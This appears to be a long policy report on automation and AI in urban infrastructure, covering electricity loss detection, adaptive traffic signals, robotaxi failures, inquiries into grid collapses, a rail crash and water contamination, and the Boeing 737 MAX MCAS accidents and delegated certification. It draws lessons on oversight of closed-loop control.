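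To detect losses, a utility first compares the electricity a transformer delivers with what its customers' meters record. Suppose the transformer delivers 10,000 kilowatt-hours in a month and the meters record 8,200. If the wires lose about 300 kilowatt-hours as heat, about 1,500 are missing because of theft, a faulty meter or a customer listed under the wrong transformer. A model can then search for customers with suspicious readings, such as a shop whose recorded use fell by half while its neighbours' use stayed the same. An inspector then visits to check whether the model was right.

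Inspectors rarely visit customers the model hasn't flagged, so the company can count the customers wrongly flagged but not the thefts the model missed. If inspectors also visited a few customers chosen at random each month, the company could estimate both.

Neither use controls the grid. Distribution automation, which can isolate a fault and restore supply from another line, comes closer, but it usually follows fixed rules. Many smart meters can disconnect a customer remotely, which creates a less obvious route to control. If a company let its loss model trigger those disconnections, a tool that had only advised inspectors would be cutting off households, without anyone changing the model. The survey of utilities in Tamil Nadu and Odisha by the think tank CSIS covers their readiness to use AI, not how much authority they give it.

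### Adaptive traffic signals

An adaptive traffic signal counts approaching vehicles, estimates the queue on each street and changes how long each light stays green. Some systems also coordinate neighbouring junctions so that a group of cars meets several green lights in a row. A conflict monitor still prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time.

Suppose two single-lane streets meet at a junction with a 90-second signal cycle. Changing between greens takes 10 seconds per cycle, leaving 80 seconds of green. If a car passes every two seconds, at most 40 cars can get through per cycle. Each cycle, 24 cars arrive on the main street and 12 on the side street. A fixed split of 40 seconds each lets only 20 cars through from the main street, so its queue grows by four cars every cycle and reaches 80 after half an hour. An adaptive signal can prevent this by giving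 the main street at least 48 seconds.

At rush hour, 30 cars might arrive on the main street and 20 on the side street in each signal cycle. The junction can still pass only 40, so the queues grow by ten cars per cycle whatever the signal does. The software can only change which street waits longer. Adaptive signals therefore help most where traffic is uneven but the junction has some spare capacity, and many junctions in fast-growing cities have no spare capacity for hours at a time.

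The World Bank's 2026 report cites field results from Hangzhou in China and Cologne in Germany, where delays fell by 10–15%, which is useful if it lasts. Researchers also use simulated versions of both cities' roads as standard tests for signal software, so anyone citing the figures should check which ones come from real streets. A new system will also look much better compared with signal timings that nobody has updated for ten years than with timings that an engineer revised last month.

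Google's Green Light proposes traffic-light timing changes to city engineers and needs no new equipment on the street. Its users include Rio de Janeiro, Jakarta and several Indian cities, such as Kolkata and Bengaluru. Google's early figures are up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are the best cases, and an average across all the junctions where engineers accepted a change would be more informative. Google uses its own driving data both to recommend changes and to measure their effect, so a city that wants an independent check could film a few junctions for a week before and after a change.

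Even good before-and-after data can mislead if engineers pick the worst junctions to change. Roadworks or a broken-down bus may have caused part of the delay in the first month, in which case traffic would have improved anyway. The city could leave some equally bad junctions unchanged for comparison. This costs little when the service is free and engineers can apply the changes in stages.

In Dhaka, the authorities have paid for repeated signal projects, but police have kept directing traffic by hand. An officer can see a blocked exit or an ambulance that a detector misses, and may have good reason to distrust lights that drivers ignore. But an officer at one junction can't see how a long green affects the next one. Dhaka's projects would look successful if judged by the number of signals installed. Most signal controllers could record how many hours each junction ran automatically, which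 would show whether the signals controlled any traffic.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Robotaxis depend on the same infrastructure as other road users, and sometimes on more. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed. Robotaxis also stalled on roads in Wuhan, China, in 2026.

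Stopping is a reasonable fallback when one car meets a problem it can't handle, but it works badly when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can clear 40 cars a minute, so if 600 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes, possibly blocking a fire engine. A team with ample staff for a normal day can be too small when a whole district loses power.

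San Francisco rarely has such large power cuts, but many fast-growing cities have outages every week, and mobile networks may fail soon afterwards when their batteries run down. A trial held while the traffic signals and data connection are working would be a poor test of safety in those cities. Before granting a licence, a city could ask the company to switch off the signals and the data link in a closed area and show how 50 cars clear the road.

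### Pilots that leave no record

Operators and vendors publish most of the reports on AI in city infrastructure, and both have reasons to publish successes. Suppose 20 utilities try a product that has no effect, and each one's electricity use per cubic metre varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of 5%. If only the five with the best results issue press releases, those five will report an average saving of about 6%, even if all of them report their results truthfully.

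Failures do sometimes appear in documents written for other purposes. Bengaluru's engineers told JICA that they had tried Japanese leak-detection equipment, but background noise and the many underground pipes and cables made it impractical to use widely. They also mentioned ultrasonic flow meters that had lost accuracy over time. The board's previous monitoring centre opened in 2014, tracked only a few measurements and was nearing the end of its life by 2025. All this would help another city considering similar equipment, but it appears in the minutes of a lender's survey, where few buyers would look.

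The reports are better evidence of what is technically possible than of how often it works. They provide especially weak evidence on closed-loop control in poorly staffed utilities, because the strongest examples of control come from capable operators such as K-water. They also rarely follow a system for long enough to show who maintains it after launch. By July 2026, Bengaluru's water board had a new chairman, N. Manjula, who took over responsibility for the pumps and for the claimed saving of Rs 40 crore.

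A public register could reduce this bias if cities had to enter each pilot before it started, with its baseline, its end date and the person responsible for reporting the result. An entry with no result after the end date would at least show that a pilot took place. For the leak-detection pilot in south Bengaluru, the result would be due in early 2028. The board could still record the number of leaks crews now find per month and per dig, before the robots have much effect on it.

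## Official inquiries into water, power and rail failures

An operator cannot hide a blackout or a cholera outbreak as it can a failed AI pilot, and governments often order an inquiry afterwards. The failures described here involved overheated clamps, miswired signals and sewage in drinking water, and AI caused none of them. The inquiries are still useful because they record how operators and regulators with little oversight capacity handled ordinary faults, and the same people would have to handle the faults of an AI system.

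A dangerous fault can persist because nobody responsible for the equipment knows about it, because somebody knows but doesn't tell the people who could fix it, or because those people know but don't fix it in time. A new sensor can reveal an undetected fault, but it adds little if the regulator has already described the fault in writing.

### Pakistan's blackout of January 2023

At 07:30 on 23 January 2023, a limit on wind generation in Pakistan ended, and the wind farms added about 500 megawatts (MW) to the grid. Power from the south had to travel north along about 1,100 kilometres of line, and a large plant at Guddu that could have supported the voltage was out of service. The voltage sagged and the system began to oscillate. At 07:32, the Ghazi Barotha hydropower station in the north shut down one unit and began reducing the output of another. Operators normally cut generation when the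 frequency is rising, but this cut made the north rely more on the overloaded line. Two minutes later, the whole grid collapsed.

The News' *NEPRA holds six entities responsible for January power breakdown* gives the sequence of events from a 34-page inquiry report by NEPRA, Pakistan's national electricity regulator. The breakdown left 220 million people without power, according to Aaj English TV's *Power outage caused by excess electricity production, says govt inquiry* (2023).

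Restoring the supply took about 20 hours. Power stations normally need electricity from the grid to start, so after a total collapse a few must start without it, which is called a black start. Nine attempts to re-energise the network from the Tarbela dam failed. NEPRA found the black-start equipment highly questionable at every plant but one. The national control centre had no working SCADA system, so its staff could not see conditions across the network, and investigators had no complete record of the order in which equipment had tripped.

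Karachi's grid should have survived on its own after its supplier, K-Electric, lost 521 MW of imports through its main link, because automatic devices disconnected 624 MW of demand. Then a 249 MW generating unit tripped, and the rest of the company's generation followed. In its *Order of the Authority in the Matter of Show Cause Notice* (2025) to K-Electric, the regulator NEPRA found no credible technical reason for that first trip. It also took the repeated failure of the company's black-start plants as a sign of too little rehearsal. K-Electric replied that one of the plants had passed a drill two months before the blackout. A drill on a normal day is weak evidence that a plant can restart a dead network, where voltage and load jump each time engineers reconnect a district.

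### Two earlier warnings in Pakistan

NEPRA knew about the weak restart arrangements before January 2023. An earlier national blackout, in January 2021, had also lasted about 20 hours, and the regulator completed its *Inquiry Report Regarding Total Power System Collapse on 09th January, 2021* (2021) within a month. In September 2022, it ordered the state grid company, then called NTDC, to agree operating procedures with every power plant, study where the country needed black-start equipment, and report back within a month. This work was unfinished when the national grid collapsed again in January 2023.

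A partial blackout occurred between the order and that collapse, on 13 October 2022. NEPRA's *Partial System Collapse Occurred on October 13th, 2022* traces it to a temporary connection for two nuclear reactors near Karachi. NTDC had not finished the permanent line, so it had connected the reactors to the grid with conductor about 26 years old and whatever clamps were available. The clamps overheated and broke. Operators kept customers supplied for 19 minutes, until a false signal disconnected another line in the north and the grid split in two.

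The same false signal recurred two days later, and NTDC's telecoms department had still not explained it when the inquiry committee visited. The committee saw that the conductor on the repaired connection was bulging. It also found that the recommendations from the 2021 inquiry were "still under implementation". NEPRA had set up the committee only in April 2023, six months after the partial collapse and almost three months after the national one.

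The penalties also came late. NEPRA fined NTDC Rs 50 million in 2022 for the January 2021 blackout, according to The News' *NEPRA slaps Rs50m fine on NTDC over nationwide blackout in Jan 2021* (2022). In October 2025 it fined K-Electric Rs 25 million (about $90,000) for the January 2023 failure. The company called the penalty "surprising" in The Express Tribune's *NEPRA slaps Rs25 million fine on K-Electric*. The News' *National grid operator fined Rs25m over 2022 partial blackout* (2026) reports that the fine for the October 2022 collapse, also Rs 25 million, came in April 2026.

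NEPRA's inquiry found that failed black starts at the hydropower stations of Wapda, the state water and power authority, were a main cause of the slow recovery. NEPRA later cleared Wapda of any fault in the delay, according to Business Recorder. It also dropped a case against a state-owned thermal plant that had been slow to reconnect, according to The News' *Nepra clears Punjab's QATPL over 2023 blackout delays, drops penalty case* (2026).

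The order about operating procedures is the clearest test of what a regulator can achieve once it knows about a fault. In 2025, more than two years after the deadline, the grid company had signed procedures with 73 of 117 plants. One plant was demanding 72 extra hours to reconnect after a blackout. The company tested black-start equipment only after NEPRA began legal proceedings. NEPRA had threatened a fine of up to Rs 200 million, plus Rs 100,000 for each day of default, in its *Show Cause Notice Under Regulation 4(8) & 4(9)* (2024), but it imposed Rs 25 million.

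The grid company argued that it held one of six seats on the committee that agrees each procedure and couldn't force a plant to sign. NEPRA, the regulator, replied in its *Order of the Authority in the Matter of Show Cause Notice* (2025) that the contracts allow disputes to go to an expert or to arbitration, and that some of the disputed points were technical matters within the company's own remit. Both sides may be partly right. When six parties each hold a veto, any of them can delay a procedure, and fining one puts little pressure on the other five.

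### Nigeria's repeated grid collapses

Nigeria's grid collapses often, and sources disagree on how many times it has done so. ICIR (2019), a Nigerian centre for investigative journalism, counted at least 206 total or partial collapses between 2010 and May 2019. The Guardian Nigeria's *Despite $7.5b investment, TCN lapses, rot push grid collapses to 138* counts 138 in roughly the decade after privatisation. Akintayo (2021), in *TCN doctors report on 2020 system collapses*, accuses the Transmission Company of Nigeria (TCN) of under-reporting. The regulator's data for 2020 listed only three total collapses. TCN's own officials investigate collapses, so outsiders have little to check the company's count against.

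A typical grid collapse begins when generation and demand stop matching. If a large power station trips, frequency starts to fall within seconds. Other stations must raise their output quickly, or the operator must disconnect customers, before more stations shut down automatically to avoid damage. Operators in Nigeria have had to do this without seeing the whole network. In its 2022 annual report, as quoted by National Economy, the Nigerian Electricity Regulatory Commission (NERC) called the lack of SCADA "a major causal factor" in poor frequency management.

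In November 2022, the chairman of the Transmission Company of Nigeria (TCN) announced a SCADA system to help investigate grid collapses (Nairametrics, *TCN to acquire supervisory control and data acquisition to investigate collapses*, 2022). TCN also said that generating and distribution companies shared the blame. Without a time-stamped record of who disconnected what, each company can accuse the others. Pakistan had the same problem a week after its 2023 blackout, when the companies gave the power regulator, NEPRA, contradictory accounts and none would accept responsibility (Daily Times, *Committee formed to probe Jan 23 power system collapse*).

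The SCADA project, a $56 million scheme launched in 2024 with World Bank support, then fell behind schedule, according to TechCabal's *This missing tech is why Nigeria's grid keeps collapsing*. TCN said it was about 69% complete by March 2025, with more than 3,000 of 5,400 kilometres of fibre-optic cable in place. It missed its mid-2025 target and still wasn't operating when TechCabal published the article. The Whistler's *NERC Steps Up Oversight To End Grid Collapse Incidents* reports that in 2026 NERC's chairman called the collapses a national embarrassment and said the commission had stepped up its monitoring of the project.

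SCADA alone would not stop the collapses. An expert quoted in The Frontier's *Why systems collapse won't end soon* also wants spinning reserve, generators kept below full power so they can raise output at once. Without that reserve, an operator who sees the frequency falling can do little except cut off customers.

### Altered signalling circuits in Odisha

On 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express approached Bahanaga Bazar station in Odisha, India. According to India Infra Hub's *Human Error, Multiple Lapses Caused Balasore Train Tragedy*, the signal was green for the main line, but the points (the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another) were set for a side track where a goods train was standing. The express hit the goods train, and the wreck involved a second passenger train. The crash killed 288 people, according to BusinessLIVE's *Faulty signal repairs caused deadly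 India rail crash* (2023), and 293 by a later count.

Railway interlocking is meant to prevent this combination of signal and points, but it detects the position of the points only through its circuits, which staff had altered. Scroll's *Faulty signalling, botched repairs led to Odisha train accident* reports that the Commissioner of Railway Safety, who investigated the crash, found that staff had done faulty work twice, first in 2018 and again a few hours before the crash, while replacing an electric barrier at a level crossing. They had no standard circuit diagram to work from. Wrong labels on the wires had gone unnoticed for years, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Wrong Labelling of Location Box Wires Led to Mix-Up*, an exam-preparation site's summary of the findings.

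The railway had not detected the wiring fault at this station, but it had already seen a similar one. According to Sambad English's *Wrong signalling caused train accident in Odisha's Balasore*, the Commissioner concluded that corrective measures after an earlier incident involving incorrect wiring would have prevented the crash. The railway had treated the earlier case as a local repair when it should have checked other stations for the same mistake.

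The Commissioner blamed "lapses at multiple levels" in the signalling and telecommunications department, according to The Wire. Madhyamam's *Balasore accident*, citing unnamed sources, adds that he held station operations staff accountable and left the question of possible outside interference to India's Central Bureau of Investigation. He recommended a campaign to update wiring diagrams. The railway minister reported the Commissioner's finding on the cause to the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament.

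Up-to-date diagrams would help, but a functional test gives more direct protection because it works even if every label in the box is wrong. After any work on the circuits, staff could take a few minutes to set the points to the side track and confirm that the main-line signal stays red.

### Cholera at Hammanskraal

Cholera broke out in May 2023 in Hammanskraal, a settlement north of Pretoria that gets its water from the City of Tshwane. The national water department commissioned an independent study from the Water Research Commission on 31 May, when 20 people had died, and the toll later reached 32, according to Daily Maverick.

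The Water Research Commission's study did not find the source of the Hammanskraal cholera outbreak. In *Outcomes of the Water Research Commission's independent investigation*, Ubomba-Jaswa (2023) explained that outbreaks are hard to trace because some infected people show no symptoms. SAnews' *Study unable to pinpoint source of Hammanskraal cholera outbreak* reports that her team found a cholera strain in a stream that flows into the local river, but none at the Rooiwal sewage works or the Temba drinking-water works. The team also found both plants dysfunctional. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that cholera was not found in the township's tap water either. Because sampling began after the outbreak, these negative results don't rule out earlier contamination.

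The city already knew of the trouble at Rooiwal and had failed for years to fix the works. South Africa's Public Protector, who investigates complaints against public bodies, upheld the allegation that Tshwane had failed to supply water fit to drink, according to TimesLIVE's *Hammanskraal not receiving clean water due to partially functional and dysfunctional state* (2023). Jacaranda FM's *Tshwane failed to provide clean water to Hammanskraal* reports that she also made adverse findings against the provincial government and the national water department, which had commissioned the first study.

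South African law expects a local water services authority to oversee the company or agency that provides the water, but in most places the same municipality does both jobs, which may explain why nobody forced a repair. "So who is policing who?" asked Jennifer Molwantwa, head of the Water Research Commission, in BusinessLIVE's report.

The Public Protector gave the city 60 days to produce a repair plan, according to allAfrica's *Following the cholera outbreak in Hammanskraal, the City needs to comply*. The president authorised a state anti-corruption unit to investigate the contract for upgrading Rooiwal, according to the South African Government's *Minister Senzo Mchunu welcomes tender probe of Rooiwal Waste Water Treatment Works*. Neither step depended on knowing the source of the cholera. A sewage works that releases harmful bacteria needs fixing whether or not it caused this outbreak.

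### Sewage in Indore's drinking water

Between late December 2025 and late February 2026, 36 people reportedly died after drinking contaminated water in Bhagirathpura, a district of Indore in central India. A judicial commission linked 24 of the deaths to sewage in water from the city corporation's pipes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Judicial Panel Links 24 Indore Water Deaths To Sewage Contamination*.

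Residents had reportedly complained about the water for several days before the deaths became news, and the authorities did nothing, according to The Hitavada's *MP dirty water deaths* (2026). The city may have known about the problem for about eight years, if water samples from 2017–18 were bad. On 6 January 2026, the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2026) demanded the state pollution board's report on those samples and the tender files for new drinking-water pipes.

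In January, the state counted 16 deaths, while petitioners and the press counted about 30, according to Verdictum. The state told the court it had traced the contamination to a public toilet and demolished it, but the petitioners' lawyer said nobody had established the cause (The Wire, 2026). Demolishing the toilet may have removed a hazard, but it also destroyed evidence that an independent engineer could have examined.

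The commission then told the court that it lacked water tests, post-mortem findings, pipeline data and residents' complaints, according to Free Press Journal's *Indore water tragedy*. The court gave the city corporation ten days to hand over the missing files, according to Free Press Journal's *High Court slams IMC for delay in submitting documents*. An outside investigator could not easily tell whether the corporation couldn't find its own records or didn't want to share them.

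In July 2026, a national environmental tribunal ordered a statewide review of drinking water (The Hitavada, *After 36 deaths, NGT orders State-wide drinking water review*, 2026). The commission's nearly 600-page report on the Indore water deaths remained confidential, and in November two petitioners asked the court to publish it (Telangana Today, *MP High Court moved for public disclosure of Indore water deaths report*, 2026). Until it is published, engineers in other cities cannot check their own pipes for the faults it identifies.

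### Mexico City and the investigator it rejected

On 3 May 2021, an elevated section of Mexico City's metro Line 12 collapsed, killing 26 people. The city government hired DNV, a Norwegian certification company, to find out why. In September, DNV blamed steel studs that should have joined the line's steel beams to the concrete above them. Builders had welded some badly, put others in the wrong place and left some out, according to AP (2021).

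The studs make the steel and concrete bend as one thick beam. Without them, each layer bends separately. Two identical planks glued together are four times as stiff as the same planks stacked loose, so a bridge with failed studs can be much weaker than its drawings suggest.

The line's problems were well known. Part of it closed in 2014 for 18 months of repairs, and a city investigation found defective materials and questionable supervision, which led to prosecutions. An earthquake in 2017 then cracked several columns, including one near the later collapse, according to ENR's *DNV tapped to investigate Mexico City subway collapse*. Blancas Ramírez, Hernández Rojo and Arellano Gault (2018) called the line a foretold organisational disaster in *Un desastre organizacional anunciado*. In the same journal issue, Salazar Rebolledo (2018) argued in *La ausencia de rendición de cuentas en el conflicto*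 that the mere existence of oversight bodies had not produced accountability. Both articles described a city with plenty of auditors and little follow-through, though neither predicted that the studs would fail.

DNV's early findings concerned the line's construction under a previous mayor. Its third report, in 2022, also found no evidence of routine maintenance inspections after the line was complete. This implicated later administrations, including that of the serving mayor, Claudia Sheinbaum. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico City Metro crash report cites faults by presidential hopefuls' administrations* notes that both mayors were then hoping to become president.

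Sheinbaum called the third report "biased and false", and the city filed a civil complaint against DNV, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico City rejects Metro crash report, plans legal action against investigator*. The city also alleged a conflict of interest involving an anti-corruption group and at first refused to publish the report, according to Riviera Maya News' *Government of Mexico City cancels DNV contract due to conflict of interest*. It later published the report. DNV maintained in its *Media statement regarding Mexico City Metro line investigation* that its work was complete, on time and in line with the agreed method.

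The Mexico City Government also argued that an inspection under the maintenance manual would not have prevented the collapse, because DNV had itself called the manual deficient. This may be true, but a deficient manual is also a maintenance failure. The timing of the dispute is at least suspicious, because the city began disputing DNV's work when the findings extended to the administration that had hired the firm. Any auditor that has to examine its own client faces the same pressure.

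Two of the builders, ICA and Carso, agreed to carry out and pay for the repair, according to Mexico News Daily's *Report cites missing bolts, poor welding as factors*.

### Undetected, unreported and unrepaired faults

Most of these failures involved more than one kind of fault, and sorting them takes some judgement.

| Failure | Undetected | Unreported | Unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2023 | Black-start equipment that failed under real conditions | None established | No SCADA at the control centre; no agreed restart times for many plants |
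| Nigeria | Exact causes of many collapses | Some collapses in 2020, according to Akintayo | Lack of a working SCADA system |
| Odisha | Wrong wiring at the station | None established | Wiring practices after an earlier incident |
| Hammanskraal | Source of the cholera | None established | Rooiwal sewage works |
| Indore | Point where sewage entered, which is disputed | Complaints, if they never reached the engineers | Dirty water that residents had complained about |
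| Line 12 | Bad and missing studs | None established | Weak supervision and maintenance after known defects |

In every case, a responsible body knew about a problem and had not fixed it. Inquiries are bad at finding faults that went unreported, because somebody has to admit to having kept quiet, so such faults may be more common than they look. A worker who noticed the wrong labels in Odisha years before the collision would have had good reason not to mention it afterwards.

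The pattern also depends on which events get an inquiry. Suppose 100 cities have old pipes and ignore complaints about dirty water, and people die in two of them. Inquiries will find that officials ignored warnings in both, but nobody will investigate the other 98, or a city that received the same complaints and fixed the pipe. The reports therefore explain how failures happen much better than they show how often an unrepaired fault leads to one. Known faults also leave letters and minutes for investigators to find, which probably makes them look more common than they are.

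Inquiries can also protect the bodies that set them up. NEPRA asked its October 2022 committee to examine causes, responsibility, restoration and earlier recommendations. The instructions did not cover NEPRA's own conduct, such as the 20 months it took after the 2021 blackout to issue its order on procedures. But some inquiries are critical even when their sponsor has a stake in the findings. The Water Research Commission, working for the national water department, said publicly that both plants near Hammanskraal were dysfunctional.

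### What AI would have changed

AI could have helped most with the complaints in Indore. Suppose a city of 100 neighbourhoods normally gets 50 complaints about dirty water a day, or one every two days from each neighbourhood. If complaints arrive independently, six from one neighbourhood in a single day would happen by chance only about once in two years anywhere in the city. A clerk with a map could spot that cluster, but a language model could do it faster when complaints arrive as phone calls, letters and messages in several languages. A technician with a hand kit could then test the water for chlorine, which sewage uses up. Somebody would still have to shut off the supply and send tankers, and the reports from Indore describe several days when nobody acted.

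Software could have warned of the oscillations in Pakistan. NEPRA's committee recommended phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current many times a second, and a model could learn to recognise dangerous swings in their data. Any warning and response would have had to come less than five minutes after wind power increased. A fixed limit on how fast wind output could rise while the Guddu plant was off would have needed neither AI nor a quick reaction.

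AI could also be put to the more modest use of comparing records. Staff at Thar Energy, a power plant, told the October 2022 inquiry that a device for damping oscillations was active, but the control centre listed it as inactive. A program could flag such contradictions every week across all 117 plants. An engineer would have to visit the plant to find out which record was right.

AI would not have helped with the 44 missing procedures in Pakistan, the unfinished fibre-optic cable in Nigeria or the failed contract at Rooiwal. The city already knew that Rooiwal was at high risk of failure, so a model that predicted this would have added no new information. The prediction might have made the city's inaction harder to defend in court, if the city had kept it and handed it over.

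Some of these failures could have been worse with AI. A traffic-management AI in Odisha that took the position of the points from the altered circuits would have sent the express through without detecting the error, much as flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An AI that sets a power line's limit from the weather and temperature could have raised the load on the temporary connection in Karachi, because its model would assume standard clamps. In both cases, the danger is that the equipment on site differs from the records, which is common where cities build quickly.

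AI would also bring a software vendor into the disputes that follow a failure. The companies in Pakistan's power system already contradicted each other, and a vendor would have its own account and perhaps the only copy of the logs. Indore's commission struggled to get tender files from an office in the same city. Getting a model's records from a supplier abroad would probably take longer, unless the contract required that the operator keep a copy.

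Regulators can use inquiry reports as a simple test of whether an operator is ready for closed-loop control, by counting how many recommendations from the last inquiry it has carried out. NTDC made 11 recommendations to itself after the October 2022 collapse. When NEPRA's committee checked seven months later, the company had fully carried out one, the routine maintenance of transmission lines, and partly carried out four. A regulator could let an operator with that record use AI for advice, but not let software switch lines until the operator has fully carried out the other ten recommendations.

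## Imported automation: the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and aviation's checks on national regulators

A city that buys an AI controller from abroad has to trust tests that somebody else did. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of such trust going wrong in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia flew it, relying on that approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The software involved followed fixed rules rather than using AI, but it moved the controls without a pilot's command, so it was a form of closed-loop control.

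### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wings lose lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

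MCAS used only one of the two sensors. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could tilt the stabiliser back (trim it) with electric switches, but MCAS would act again if the false reading continued. To stop MCAS, they had to turn off electric power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches and then trim with a hand wheel.

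Boeing had evidence that this might be too much to ask of pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS malfunctioned, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. In March 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speeds, without repeating its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

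Hours after approving that change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing had a financial reason to play down new functions, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA settled on computer-based training that it expected to take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed it and talked one of them out of it.

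The MAX was also supposed to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Because of a software error, it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. Lion Air's manual described the alert as if it worked.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with an angle-of-attack sensor that a company in Florida had rebuilt. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely.

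The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches or the movements of the stabiliser. The next morning, a new crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The Indonesian investigators blamed both the aircraft's design and local maintenance. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), an undisclosed system took its data from only one sensor, which was faulty, and nobody fixed the fault because the log entry was incomplete. Euronews (2019) reports that the investigators also found inadequate training. The investigation lists nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019) explains in *Lion Air Flight 610* that it treats Boeing as the catalyst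 but holds that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

The mechanic supplied photographs as evidence that he had tested the new sensor, but the investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. A regulator that only checks whether a utility has filed proof of a sensor test could be fooled in the same way.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA issued advice to pilots that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, when they asked about it. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

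Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its left sensor failed just after take-off. The sensor's manufacturer concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit it, according to comments on the accident by the BEA, the French air accident investigator. A stall warning began to shake the control column, and the captain tried repeatedly to engage the autopilot.

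After the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled back with at least 100 pounds of force but trimmed for only two seconds. When MCAS acted a second time, he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled the second movement but not the first. The stabiliser was still at 2.3 units when the crew used the cutout switches.

The engines were still at take-off power, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots, and the force of the air made the control column and the hand wheel too heavy to manage. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, so the crew had apparently restored the electric power. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

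The cutout switches had saved the earlier Lion Air flight, but here the crew used them when the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying too fast. A city's fallback can also come too late. If a pump controller empties a reservoir before anyone switches it off, the operators who take over have no stored water left.

### The dispute over the crew

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau concluded in its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of false sensor data, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The head of the investigation blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with the system early, according to Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max crash*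 (2022).

The BEA wanted the report to add five contributing factors, though it did not deny that MCAS played a part. Before MCAS first acted, the crew had not followed the procedures for a stall warning or for unreliable airspeed. The captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot, had trimmed too little and had not reduced power. The fifth factor was that the airline had sent out the information about MCAS through an electronic document system and could not tell whether pilots had read or understood it.

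The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also wanted the report to cover the crew's performance. International rules let countries participating in an investigation ask for their comments to be attached to the final report. Ethiopia left the American comments out, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. John Lauber, a former member of the board, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that ignoring other factors means missing safety lessons.

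Each country had interests at stake. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the country's accident investigators belong to the transport ministry. The United States had built and certified the aircraft. The BEA's criticisms deserve particular weight because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and is therefore harder to accuse of protecting Boeing.

They give better evidence of what the crew did than of whether another crew would have survived. The BEA reports that crews in a Boeing simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until the column felt light. But people in a simulator session know that something is about to go wrong, and Boeing's own test pilot had been slow to react. Three crews faced a false MCAS activation in service, and the only one that landed had a third pilot to help. The crew's mistakes probably reduced the chance of recovery on flight 302, and the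 airline could have trained its pilots better, but it was still unreasonable to let one broken sensor put an aircraft into a dive.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS set limits much like those a water utility could put on a chlorine controller. In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column.

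### Boeing employees as the FAA's checkers

Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a new aircraft's design meet the rules. Aviation regulators around the world do this because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best and no regulator could afford to employ them all. The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for its own staff.

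For the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

One of these delegates asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the House committee found no sign that the concerns reached the FAA. At least four delegates knew about the ten-second test. In many cases no rule required them to tell the FAA.

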